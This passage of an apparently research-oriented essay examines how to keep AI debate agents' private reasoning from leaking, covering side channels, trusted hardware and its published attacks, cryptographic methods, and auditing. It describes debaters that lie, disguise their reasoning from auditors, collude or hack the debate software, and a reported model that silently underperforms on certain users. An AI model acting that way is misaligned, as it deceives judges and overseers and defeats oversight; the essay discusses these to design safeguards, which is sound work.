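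Green and colleagues found that models mostly do this because they recall a fact by writing it down. When the researchers removed private data from the reasoning, the models performed worse. Alice has the same difficulty, since she can hardly plan an argument about the amendment without mentioning it.

When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 175, the share of final answers that leaked nothing rose by about 10 percentage points. But the share of reasoning that contained private data also rose, by about 12 points.

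More recent tests show the same problem. Otroshi Shahreza found that in 3% to 49% of replies, depending on the model, protected data appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. Summaries of the reasoning can also expose protected information. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password in its answers to unauthorised requests, but the password often appeared in the reasoning summaries returned by Google's interface.

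None of this harms Alice unless her reasoning reaches Bob. It could, for example, if software fails to separate her reasoning from her speech. Software usually cuts a model's output at a marker that ends the reasoning and treats everything after it as the answer. Green and colleagues show a case in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote the marker, refused to reveal the user's age, then started reasoning again and mentioned the age. In a debate, the software would have sent that second round of reasoning to the opponent.

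Reasoning can also carry over from one turn to the next, because some systems keep it in the conversation history. Otroshi Shahreza tested this by removing a protected record after the first turn, so that only the model's reasoning still contained it, and then asking the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations. If Alice's first-round reasoning contains an argument she is saving for the last round, she might reveal it in the second.

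Published logs are a third route, and they can expose a debater long after the debate. Some AI companies return a model's reasoning to the user in encrypted blocks, which the user's software sends back on the next turn. People who post their agents' logs online often leave these blocks in because they can't read them. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes recovering 315,320 pieces of reasoning from 6,708 public logs despite the encryption. The pieces from real users' sessions contained 62 distinct access keys for online services and 33 passwords. A company that publishes the log of one contract debate could reveal how its agent will prepare for the next.

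Three rules for the software close these routes:

- A debater submits its speech through a separate command with a word limit, and the software passes on nothing else.
- The software deletes a debater's old reasoning before each new turn, unless the debater needs it to continue its plan.
- Nobody publishes a log until the software has removed all the reasoning, including the encrypted blocks.

The first rule doesn't stop a debater from putting its plans in the speech itself. A second model on Alice's side could compare her speech with her notes before submission and flag anything she meant to save for later. The operator can also keep a complete, private copy of the log for anyone who later investigates the debate.

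### Timing and message sizes

When a model processes a prompt, it calculates a large set of numbers for each token. Many servers use prompt caching, which means they store these numbers and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, so the reply starts sooner. A reply that starts quickly can therefore show that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu et al., 2025) reported that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between customers. The researchers detected this by comparing response times, and several providers changed their systems after the researchers told them. The usual fix is to give each customer a separate cache.

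That fix may not protect a debate. If one operator runs both agents through a single account, Alice and Bob count as the same customer and can still share a cache. The operator should use separate accounts or begin every prompt with a secret random string that differs between the debaters. The cache only reuses text from the start of a prompt, so different strings keep the two debaters' prompts from matching. The drawback is that the server has to process the 200-page contract once for each debater.

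This leak matters only if Bob, or someone helping him, can send prompts to the same server and time the replies. An agent that can run its own code might be able to do this, but a model that only receives text and writes a speech can't.

The size of encrypted messages can also reveal what they contain. Chatbots usually send their replies a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not their length. In a 2024 paper, *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to accurately reconstruct 29% of AI assistants' responses and identify the topic of 55%. Several companies then began adding random padding or sending words in groups.

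Those changes didn't remove the signal completely. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers used the size and timing of messages to detect conversations about a chosen topic. Across 28 models, their detectors often scored above 98% on a standard measure of accuracy. Padding, grouping words and adding dummy messages all made detection harder, but none prevented it.

Debates can avoid the problem more easily than chatbots because nobody needs to watch a speech appear word by word. Alice's software can wait until her speech is complete, pad it to the maximum length and send it at a fixed time. Her searches need similar protection if they cross a network that Bob's side can watch. The simplest solution is to give her a local copy of all the documents at the start.

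### Trusted execution environments

The measures described so far still let the operator read everything. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. Data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) run most large models, and some offer a similar mode. Zhu and colleagues tested Nvidia's H100 in 2024 and found that this mode slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%.

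Alice's company has to know that it is sending her weights and instructions to a real TEE and not to an ordinary computer. It can check through remote attestation:

1. The processor calculates a hash of the program it has loaded. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The company sends a new random number.
3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys. The processor then signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and the program's public key.
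4. The company checks the report and uses the public key to encrypt Alice's policy, which only the program in the TEE can decrypt.

Before step 4, the company's software should confirm several things:

- The signature comes from a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified and hasn't withdrawn.
- The random number is the one the company just sent. Otherwise the operator could reuse a report from before it changed the program.
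- The measurement matches a program whose source code the company has read and compiled itself.
- The program isn't running in debug mode, which would let the operator look inside.
- The processor has the latest security fixes.
- The GPU has produced its own valid report, and the connection between it and the processor is encrypted.

Attestation shows which program is running but not whether the program is safe. If the program writes Alice's drafts to a shared log, the TEE will still run it and the attestation report will still be valid. The company therefore has to read the code and make sure that only submitted speeches can leave the TEE. The company must also trust the manufacturer, which makes the signing keys, and whoever has physical access to the machine.

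Someone with physical access to a server can exploit weaknesses in how its processor protects memory. To keep memory fast, current server processors use a simple form of encryption in which the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. They also don't check that the data they read back is the latest version. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploit such weaknesses with a device attached to the memory: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The device for Battering RAM cost about $50.

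TEE.fail was the most serious for AI systems because it worked on newer memory and cost less than $1,000. The researchers extracted secret signing keys from fully updated Intel machines and showed that an attacker could use such keys to get around the protection on Nvidia's GPUs. With a stolen key, an operator can run Alice on an ordinary computer and still produce a report that passes every check in the list, until the manufacturer learns of the theft and withdraws the key. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks.

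An attacker doesn't always need physical access to the machine. In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center published StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let a machine's owner interfere with a protected program through software alone. AMD has released fixes, so the company should check which version of the security updates the machine has.

TEEs are therefore a reasonable defence against other customers, remote intruders and curious staff, but a weak one against a host who wants Alice to lose and can open the machine. Neither company should run the other's debater, even in a TEE. Each could run its own, or both could use a third party's data centre with controlled entry. With better hardware, the companies may eventually be able to relax this rule. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, plans to support work on secure hardware and cryptography for agents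 that don't trust one another.

### Secure multi-party computation

Cryptography can also hide the preparation without a protected chip. In secure multi-party computation, several servers calculate a result together, and none of them sees the data.

Suppose Alice wants two servers to use the number 6 without either learning it. She picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 71, and gives it to the first server. She gives 35 to the second, because 71 + 35 = 106, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 100. Each of these numbers, called a share, looks random on its own. To add two hidden numbers, each server adds its shares of them.

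Multiplication takes more work. To multiply hidden numbers x and y, the servers use two random numbers a and b and their product c, which they also hold only as shares. They reveal the differences d = x − a and e = y − b, then calculate

xy = c + db + ea + de

If x = 6, y = 7, a = 2 and b = 3, then c = 6, d = 4 and e = 4. The formula gives 6 + 12 + 8 + 16 = 42, which is 6 × 7. The servers can safely reveal d and e because a and b are random and secret. Each server can then calculate its share of the answer on its own, because the formula never multiplies two hidden numbers together.

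A model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion multiplications for each token, plus other operations that are even harder to do on shares. In 2023, Dong and colleagues reported that their system PUMA took about five minutes per token with a model of this size. At that speed, an opening speech of 80 tokens would take almost seven hours, and 2,000 tokens of private reasoning would take about a week. Researchers have since found faster methods, but the strongest debaters are probably much larger than this model. PUMA uses three servers and protects the data only if they all follow the protocol and no two of them combine their shares.

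The method is practical for small calculations in a debate. For example, the debaters could check whether they have chosen the same answer before either reveals it, since a debate in which both say "yes" may not be worth holding. But the result can reveal one debater's answer to the other. If Alice learns that Bob's answer differs from hers, she knows what it is when the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", but with ten possible answers she can rule out only her own.

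### Proofs of correct inference

A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. The model's owner first publishes a commitment to its weights. After each speech, the owner publishes a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produce that speech from the stated input.

A proof of what went into Bob's model can show that his side didn't use leaked notes from Alice, provided it covers his whole input and that input contains only the question, the contract and the public transcript. Such proofs don't hide Alice's preparation from whoever runs her model, because that party has to see everything to write the proof.

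Bob's company could get around this in at least two ways. It could read Alice's notes and then retrain Bob's model before committing to the weights, so the commitment has to come before she starts preparing. It could also run the model a hundred times with different random numbers and submit the speech that best answers her notes. To prevent that, the rules can fix the random numbers through a joint draw after both sides have committed to their models, so that Bob's model can produce only one valid speech.

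Proofs would also reveal a change to the model itself. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude Fable would silently perform worse if a classifier detected that someone was using it to develop frontier language models. Forethought argues that AI companies should offer guarantees about how they run a model as well as how they trained it. In a debate, an operator could secretly weaken one side in the same way.

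The main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof, which Pardasani and Singh estimate at about 15 minutes for one run of a model with zkLLM. That is manageable for a single important speech but far too slow for training, which needs many thousands of debates. The proof must also cover the private reasoning, which is usually much longer than the speech.

An alternative that takes less computation is to check a random sample of speeches. An auditor trusted by both sides reruns Bob's model with the same input and random numbers, then compares the results. If the auditor checks 5% of speeches and Bob's side cheats in 60 of them, it has about a 5% chance of escaping detection. Small rounding differences between machines can change a model's words, so the auditor needs the same hardware and software or has to allow for slight deviations.

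The table compares the three methods.

| Method | What it guarantees | Who could still see the preparation | Cost for a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | The approved program ran, and the host couldn't read its memory | Anyone who breaks the chip's protection | Usually less than 7% extra time |
| Multi-party computation | No server learned the data | Servers that combine their shares | About 5 minutes per token for a small model in 2023 |
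| Proof of inference | The agreed model produced the speech from the stated input | Whoever runs the model | About 15 minutes per run |

Only trusted execution environments currently have low enough overhead for routine use in whole debates between large models, but they also give the weakest guarantee against a determined host.

### A layout for a two-agent debate

Suppose the two companies in the contract dispute want a debate that neither can spy on. Each runs its own debater on its own computers. A neutral operator runs only the coordinating program, in a TEE at a data centre that neither company can enter, and both companies have read its code. The debate could then go as follows:

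1. At 11:00, both companies publish commitments to their models' weights. The operator publishes the question and sends each side the same set of documents.
2. Each debater prepares in a closed environment with its own notes, search tool and source of random numbers. It can't contact the other debater or the internet.
3. If the debaters need to agree on definitions, fresh copies that haven't seen any notes answer a fixed list of questions.
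4. Just before noon, each debater submits its opening through a separate command. Its software pads the text, seals it with a hash commitment and sends the seal at a fixed time.
5. Once both seals are in, the debaters open them. The coordinating program gives each debater the other's speech and nothing else.
6. In later rounds, the program holds back each speech until its turn ends. Both companies keep their private reasoning until the dispute is over.

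Each part stops a different leak.

| Part of the layout | Leak it stops |
|---|---|
| Separate computers | One side reads the other's memory or measures a shared cache |
| Separate notes, tools and documents | Bob finds Alice's drafts or sees which files she opened |
| Secret, independent random numbers | Bob uses a copy of Alice's model to reproduce her exact speech |
| No contact during preparation | A debater gives away its plan in conversation |
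| Fresh copies for early questions | A clever question or a telling refusal reveals the notes |
| A separate command for submitting speeches | Private reasoning ends up in the speech by mistake |
| Padding and fixed sending times | The length or timing of a message reveals its content |
| Hash commitments | One side changes its opening after reading the other's |
| Coordinating program in a TEE | The operator's staff read a speech early and pass it on |
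| Private logs | Bob learns Alice's methods before their next debate |

The commitments to the models' weights let an auditor check later that neither company changed its model after the debate began, but they don't stop a leak by themselves. If the verdict is worth a lot of money, the companies could also pay for a proof of inference for each opening speech. They would then have to draw the random numbers jointly, in a way that keeps each side's numbers secret from the other until the debate ends.

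A laboratory that runs both debaters for research can leave out the seals, the TEE and the proofs. It still needs separate notes and tools and different random numbers for each debater, and a program that passes on only submitted text. Before it trusts any results, it should change Alice's private notes, run the debate again and confirm that Bob's input stays exactly the same.

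## The case for letting debaters see each other's reasoning

Hiding each debater's preparation protects lies as well as honest plans. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested in their 2018 proposal that each debater receive the other's activations from earlier steps of the debate. Activations are the numbers a neural network calculates as it processes text, so they can show what a debater was working out when it wrote its last statement, including what it left unsaid.

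If debaters could see each other's reasoning, each side would have the results of the other's work as well as its own. Irving and colleagues expected this to make good play easier to learn and intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute", but they did not test it.

A liar has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling the judge, while an honest debater needs only the truth. Exposure should therefore cost the liar more. In the earlier example with two lies and one rebuttal, Alice wins half the time when both sides keep their plans secret and every time when Bob's lie leaks to her. The case for exposure has three premises:

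1. A debater that lies leaves signs of it in its reasoning, and its opponent can read them.
2. The opponent can use those signs to win.
3. An honest debater loses little when its own reasoning is open.

### Can an opponent read a lie?

Alice can read Bob's activations most easily in self-play, where both run on the same network. Two companies with different models would probably have to exchange written reasoning instead. That can reveal a lot, since Green and colleagues found that models tend to write down the facts they are using even when told not to.

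Reading a debater's reasoning can reveal a deliberate lie, but it may not reveal a mistake. If Bob has missed the amendment and sincerely believes that Schedule 4 still excludes planned maintenance, his reasoning will look like an honest debater's.

Training could also teach debaters to disguise their reasoning. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in whatever direction raises its reward, so it could shape Alice's activations to mislead Bob when he reads them. Irving and colleagues anticipated this part of the problem and proposed treating past activations as constants, so that training ignores how a change in Alice's activations would affect Bob's reply.

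This precaution doesn't work for written reasoning. A model chooses each word of its reasoning, and reinforcement learning usually makes the words that came before a win more likely. Suppose Bob loses whenever his notes say "avoid dates", because Alice reads them and asks about dates. He will gradually learn to write something harmless instead, although nobody trained him to hide anything. Leaving the reasoning out of training would prevent this, but training would then no longer directly improve it.

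Even with activations, the precaution addresses only one way that a model's lies could become hard to read. A developer who trains several models and keeps the one that wins the most debates may still choose a model whose lies are hard to read.

### Can the opponent win with what it reads?

If Bob's notes mention the amendment, Alice knows which document to look for. She can then win with the document alone, and the judge never needs to see the notes.

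She might also quote the notes to show that Bob knew his claim was false. The software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, though the judge couldn't interpret one made up of raw activations. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once an opponent exposes it, even if that leaves the original question unanswered. Under that rule, one incriminating note could decide the debate.

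An obfuscated argument contains a false step that neither side can find, which shows why discovering a lie is easier than refuting it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the opponent "can do no better than random guessing" about where the step is. Reading Bob's reasoning might show that he built the argument to confuse, but not where the false step is, because he doesn't know either.

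### What exposure costs an honest debater

The argument that truth needs no secrecy supports the third premise, but only for a debater that can prepare for every reply. Sharing also lets each debater see the other's plan. In the earlier example with eight possible lies, suppose Alice can prepare k rebuttals. If both sides keep their plans secret, she wins k/8 of the time. If both plans are open, the side that chooses last wins, because it can adapt to the other's plan.

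If a coin toss decides who chooses last, Alice wins 50% of the time for any k from 1 to 7. Mutual exposure therefore helps her if she can prepare fewer than half of the rebuttals and hurts her if she can prepare more than half. Her chance of winning rises from 12.5% to 50% with one rebuttal and falls from 87.5% to 50% with seven.

Irving and colleagues' version is less risky because it shares only activations from earlier steps. Alice reads the reasoning behind Bob's opening only after he has given the opening. If the rules also hold him to the grounds he gave, she learns where they are weak and he can't replace them. The remaining danger is that the same activations contain plans for later speeches. For example, if Alice has already chosen which of Bob's claims to spot-check, he can find that choice in her activations and learn which claims he must report truthfully. She should make such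 choices only after the sharing step.

Exposure can also discourage a debater from looking for weaknesses in its own case. To prepare well, Alice should write notes such as "clause 12 fails if the customer gave notice late". Bob could quote this as an admission even if the customer gave notice on time. If she loses debates this way, training could teach her to stop writing down her doubts, and she might prepare less well.

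### Transparency and collusion

Debate also depends on each side wanting to expose the other's lies. Two debaters that can read each other's reasoning might instead agree to keep quiet about them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies how transparency affects such cooperation.

Open-source game theory studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses a move. Duclaux and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cooperate get 2 points each and two who defect get nothing. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other loses 1. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so players with no information about each other both defect.

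Cooperation can be stable when each program can read the other. A program called DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, within a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem in logic shows that two copies of DupocBot will both find this proof if the length limit is large enough, even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. Neither player gains by switching to a program that defects, because the other player's DupocBot would then find no proof and would defect too.

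Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program only probabilities for which of eight programs it was facing. A program cooperated if the probability that it was facing one it would cooperate with was at least α, a measure of its caution. The researchers define transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities remove. They calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with higher scores became more common.

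Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 when the information reflected similarities in the programs' code instead of their behaviour. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

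These are simple programs from a small library, not language models. Some outcomes depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption about that question, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

For debate, it matters even more whether the debaters face a prisoner's dilemma at all. In a strictly zero-sum debate, they can't both gain by staying silent. Suppose both debaters tell the same lie, and each can either expose it or keep quiet. A win is worth 1, a loss −1, and a tie 0. Let b be any extra benefit each debater gets if the lie survives.

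| | The other keeps quiet | The other exposes the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | b | −1 |
| Expose the lie | 1 | 0 |

If b is 0, the debaters gain nothing jointly from silence. If b is between 0 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and letting the debaters see each other's reasoning could lead them to collude when they would otherwise expose each other. If b is greater than 1, each debater prefers to stay silent when it expects the other to do so, so they could collude without reading each other's reasoning.

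Irving and colleagues describe two ways such a benefit could arise. If a developer rewarded both agents for appearing honest, they could agree on consistent lies. Or an agent might hack the debate software so that both sides always win. Training could also have given a model a goal that a particular wrong answer would serve. Duclaux and colleagues point to reports of agents in 2026 that ended their own runs to get information for others, which suggests that real agents sometimes cooperate to their own detriment. But those agents weren't opponents in a debate.

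Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if each player can always change its move without changing what the other observes, transparency doesn't change the set of stable outcomes in which players don't choose at random. So Bob's reasoning can reassure a partner only if it would reveal a plan to betray that partner, and it can expose him only if it would reveal a lie. Sharing reasoning that debaters can't disguise may therefore help honest opponents catch liars, but it may also help two liars trust each other enough to collude.

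Secrecy doesn't rule out collusion either. One of the simplest programs in this field cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two debaters in self-play may know that they are copies, so they could collude in the same way without seeing each other's reasoning. Using different models would make this harder, but the developer would then have to find two of similar strength.

### What disclosure does in model markets

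Sharing information can also backfire when agents compete without colluding. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models in simple markets and varied only what each agent knew about the others.

One of the markets was a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. The agents each submitted one price simultaneously. The software paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on, and a pair traded if the bid was at least the asking price. In the coarse version, agents knew how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, and in the full version they also knew the exact amounts.

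With full disclosure, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 64.1% of the possible gains, down from 94.6%. The software still paired buyers and sellers who could have achieved more than 99% of the gains, but many pairs failed to trade because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less. For example, suppose an item costs the seller 60 and is worth 100 to the buyer. If the seller asks 90 and the buyer offers 70, they lose a trade worth 40.

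The effect varied between models. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1% in the same auctions, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell only from 93.6% to 92.0%. When pairs of agents exchanged two kinds of goods, full disclosure lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7% to 90.8% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of goods, full disclosure raised the gains of nine of the ten models, because exact values helped them find good exchanges among the many possible ones.

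These results are weak evidence about how accurate a debate's verdict would be. A failed trade destroys value for both sides, while the total reward in a zero-sum debate is fixed. The agents also received true facts about fixed values, whereas an opponent's reasoning could be misleading. Erdogan and colleagues call for more testing before anyone applies the results outside economics.

The experiments suggest that a developer can't assume disclosure will affect every model the same way. They also show that its effect depends on who receives the information. In one version, a mediator saw all the values and proposed exchanges that maximised total gain, which the agents could accept or reject. Full information then led to nearly the best possible results. When the agents negotiated directly in the same markets, they did better with coarse information. If debate works similarly, a debater's reasoning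 may be more useful to someone with no stake in the verdict than to the opponent.

### Revealing information on agreed terms

Competing sides can both benefit from disclosing information if each can control how the other uses it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war.

Country 1 offers to divide a disputed territory with country 2, but doesn't know how strong country 2's army is. Country 2 could show its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two locations is its weak point. Country 1 would attack if it knew the location, but it wouldn't guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little and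 the countries fight a war that harms both.

The countries can solve this by each submitting a program that reads the other's before revealing anything. Country 2's program admits the inspectors only if country 1's program commits to a fair division and no attack. If country 1 submits a different program, country 2 reveals nothing and uses its best defence.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives every player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. This includes every outcome in which no player could gain without another losing. The proof assumes that players can verify what others reveal and can bind themselves to a program. They present this as an ideal that current systems can't reach.

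The two companies in the contract dispute could use the same idea before a debate. Suppose the file containing the amendment also shows that the customer once paid an invoice late. The customer might show the file only if the supplier's software had committed to an agreed settlement and to ignoring the late payment. Both companies would then avoid the cost of the debate.

Once the debate begins and only the verdict counts, the companies have no joint gain left to share, so conditional disclosure is better suited to settling a dispute than to arguing it. It could also help debaters collude, since each could reveal its willingness to stay silent only to a partner that had committed to do the same.

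### Evidence and preparation in court

American civil courts require both sides to disclose much of their evidence before trial, a process called discovery. *The Work Product Doctrine in the State Courts* explains that reformers wanted it because surprises and incomplete facts often kept the truth from coming out. They also expected more cases to settle once both sides knew the facts.

The US Supreme Court limited discovery in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). After a tugboat sank, killing five of its crew, a lawyer for the owners interviewed the survivors. The lawyer for one victim's family asked for the survivors' statements and the other lawyer's notes. The court agreed that "mutual knowledge of all the relevant facts" was essential, but refused the request because the family's lawyer could question the survivors himself. The rule protects what a lawyer prepares for a case, known as work product.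 A court can still order a lawyer to hand over written material if it contains important facts that the other side can't reasonably get elsewhere.

The court feared that without this protection, in the words of *Hickman v. Taylor*, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten." This is similar to the worry that debaters would stop recording their doubts if their reasoning were exposed. But a lawyer can keep a plan in mind without writing it down, whereas models often reason less well when they can't write down the facts they need. Models may therefore have a stronger reason to disguise their notes than to stop writing them.

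Some lawyers think the protection goes too far. Waits, a law professor, argues that lawyers would take witness statements even without it, because they need them. Protecting the statements makes each side repeat the other's work, can deprive a party of the most reliable eyewitness accounts, and favours large organisations that can afford the extra cost.

The distinction between evidence and preparation is useful for AI debate. The operator could give both sides the amendment and the delivery receipt at the start, along with an index. Alice would then have both rebuttals, so a leak about which one she had found first would no longer matter. She would get much of the benefit of seeing Bob's plan without exposing her own.

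The analogy has limits. Irving and colleagues point out that lawyers have to argue for the side that hires them, whereas each agent in their version of debate can choose the answer it defends.

### Disclosure in competitive debate

In American policy debate, teams of students argue for or against a proposed policy, and many publish their arguments online. The Washington Urban Debate League requires its more experienced teams to list their arguments within a week of the tournament where they first use them, and to update the list six days before the next tournament. The league's *JV/Varsity Disclosure* says this leads to debates "decided on substance instead of surprise."

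Such rules mostly cover arguments that a team has already used. Equality in Forensics, a group that helps student debaters, describes a similar custom in another debate format, where teams publish every case they have presented. Under DebateDrills' *LD Club Team Policy*, students in the club disclose their opening case 30 minutes before a debate, but if nobody in the club has used it before, they say only that it is new.

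AI debates could follow the same rule by publishing the speeches, but not the reasoning, after each debate. Every future opponent would then know Bob's maintenance story. Publication should hurt true arguments less, because an opponent can prepare for one and still find no real flaw.

Publication may not stop a debater that can invent a new lie each time. A reader made a similar objection in a comment on *case disclosure part 2* (2010), a debate coach's blog post, arguing that large schools can write a new case for every round, while a student without a team can't. This is only one person's opinion, but in AI debate, a company with a large computing budget could similarly generate hundreds of new lies and test them on copies of its opponent. Waits worries that secrecy also favours the wealthier side. Equal computing budgets would help with both problems.

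Surprise may also matter less in AI debate than in competitive debate. Competitive debaters lose credit for each argument they leave unanswered, so their opponents can win by making many unfamiliar arguments. In AI debate, Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by finding a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments.

### Secrecy from the opponent, the judge and an auditor

The opponent, the judge and an auditor would each use a debater's reasoning differently, so the rules can decide separately whether each of them sees it. The opponent might use it to write a better attack or a better lie. If the judge could read it, a debater could use its "private" reasoning as an extra speech and fill it with signs of sincerity. An auditor doesn't choose the winner, so it could check the reasoning for deliberate lies, collusion or leaks without these problems.

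The table shows one possible arrangement.

| | During the debate | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Reads only submitted speeches | Reads the reasoning |
| Judge | Reads only submitted speeches | Reads the reasoning |
| Auditor | Reads both sides' reasoning but can't contact either side | Reports what it found |

The auditor would hold both sides' plans, so it could leak them. It should receive the files through a one-way connection and have no way to reply until the last speech has been submitted. If the auditor is an AI model, it should also be a different model from the debaters, to make collusion less likely.

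The auditor also needs to know that the logs are genuine. Each company can publish a hash of its debater's reasoning along with each speech, which would stop it from editing the log later unnoticed. However, a hash doesn't prove that the model produced that reasoning, because a company could prepare a harmless log in advance. A trusted execution environment could connect the log to the actual run, as long as nobody broke its protection.

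An audit can't help Alice while she is still arguing. If the auditor reports that Bob knew about the amendment only after he has won, the rules would need a way to reopen the verdict. The auditor could instead finish between the last speech and the verdict, when neither side has any plans left for an opponent to exploit. If it found a deliberate lie, it could show the relevant passage to both debaters and the judge, and allow each debater one short reply. Without a reply, Alice's note about late notice might look like an admission.

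Releasing the reasoning after the verdict lets the losing side check the audit and helps researchers estimate how often winners lie deliberately. This does little harm if the companies have only one dispute. If the same agents will meet again, the logs reveal how each one prepares, so it would be safer to withhold them until the companies have replaced those models. The speeches can still be published immediately. Developers should also keep the logs out of the data they use to train later debaters, because those debaters might otherwise learn how auditors catch lies.

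The hardest decision is whether the auditor's findings should affect the debaters' rewards. Suppose an honest debater wins 50% of its debates and a liar wins 60%. The auditor checks a quarter of all debates, detects 80% of the lies in them, and turns a liar's win into a loss when it detects the lie. The liar's win rate then falls to 0.6 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8) = 48%, below the honest debater's 50%. But a liar that learns to disguise its reasoning still wins 60%, so the penalty also gives debaters a reason to hide their lies from the auditor.

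If the audit's findings don't affect rewards, training doesn't directly encourage this disguise, but the audit doesn't discourage lying either. The developer can still use the audit to learn that deliberate lies are winning, and then change the rules or stop training. Throwing out only the debates in which the auditor found a lie would weaken the protection against disguise, because training would still reward the lies the auditor missed.
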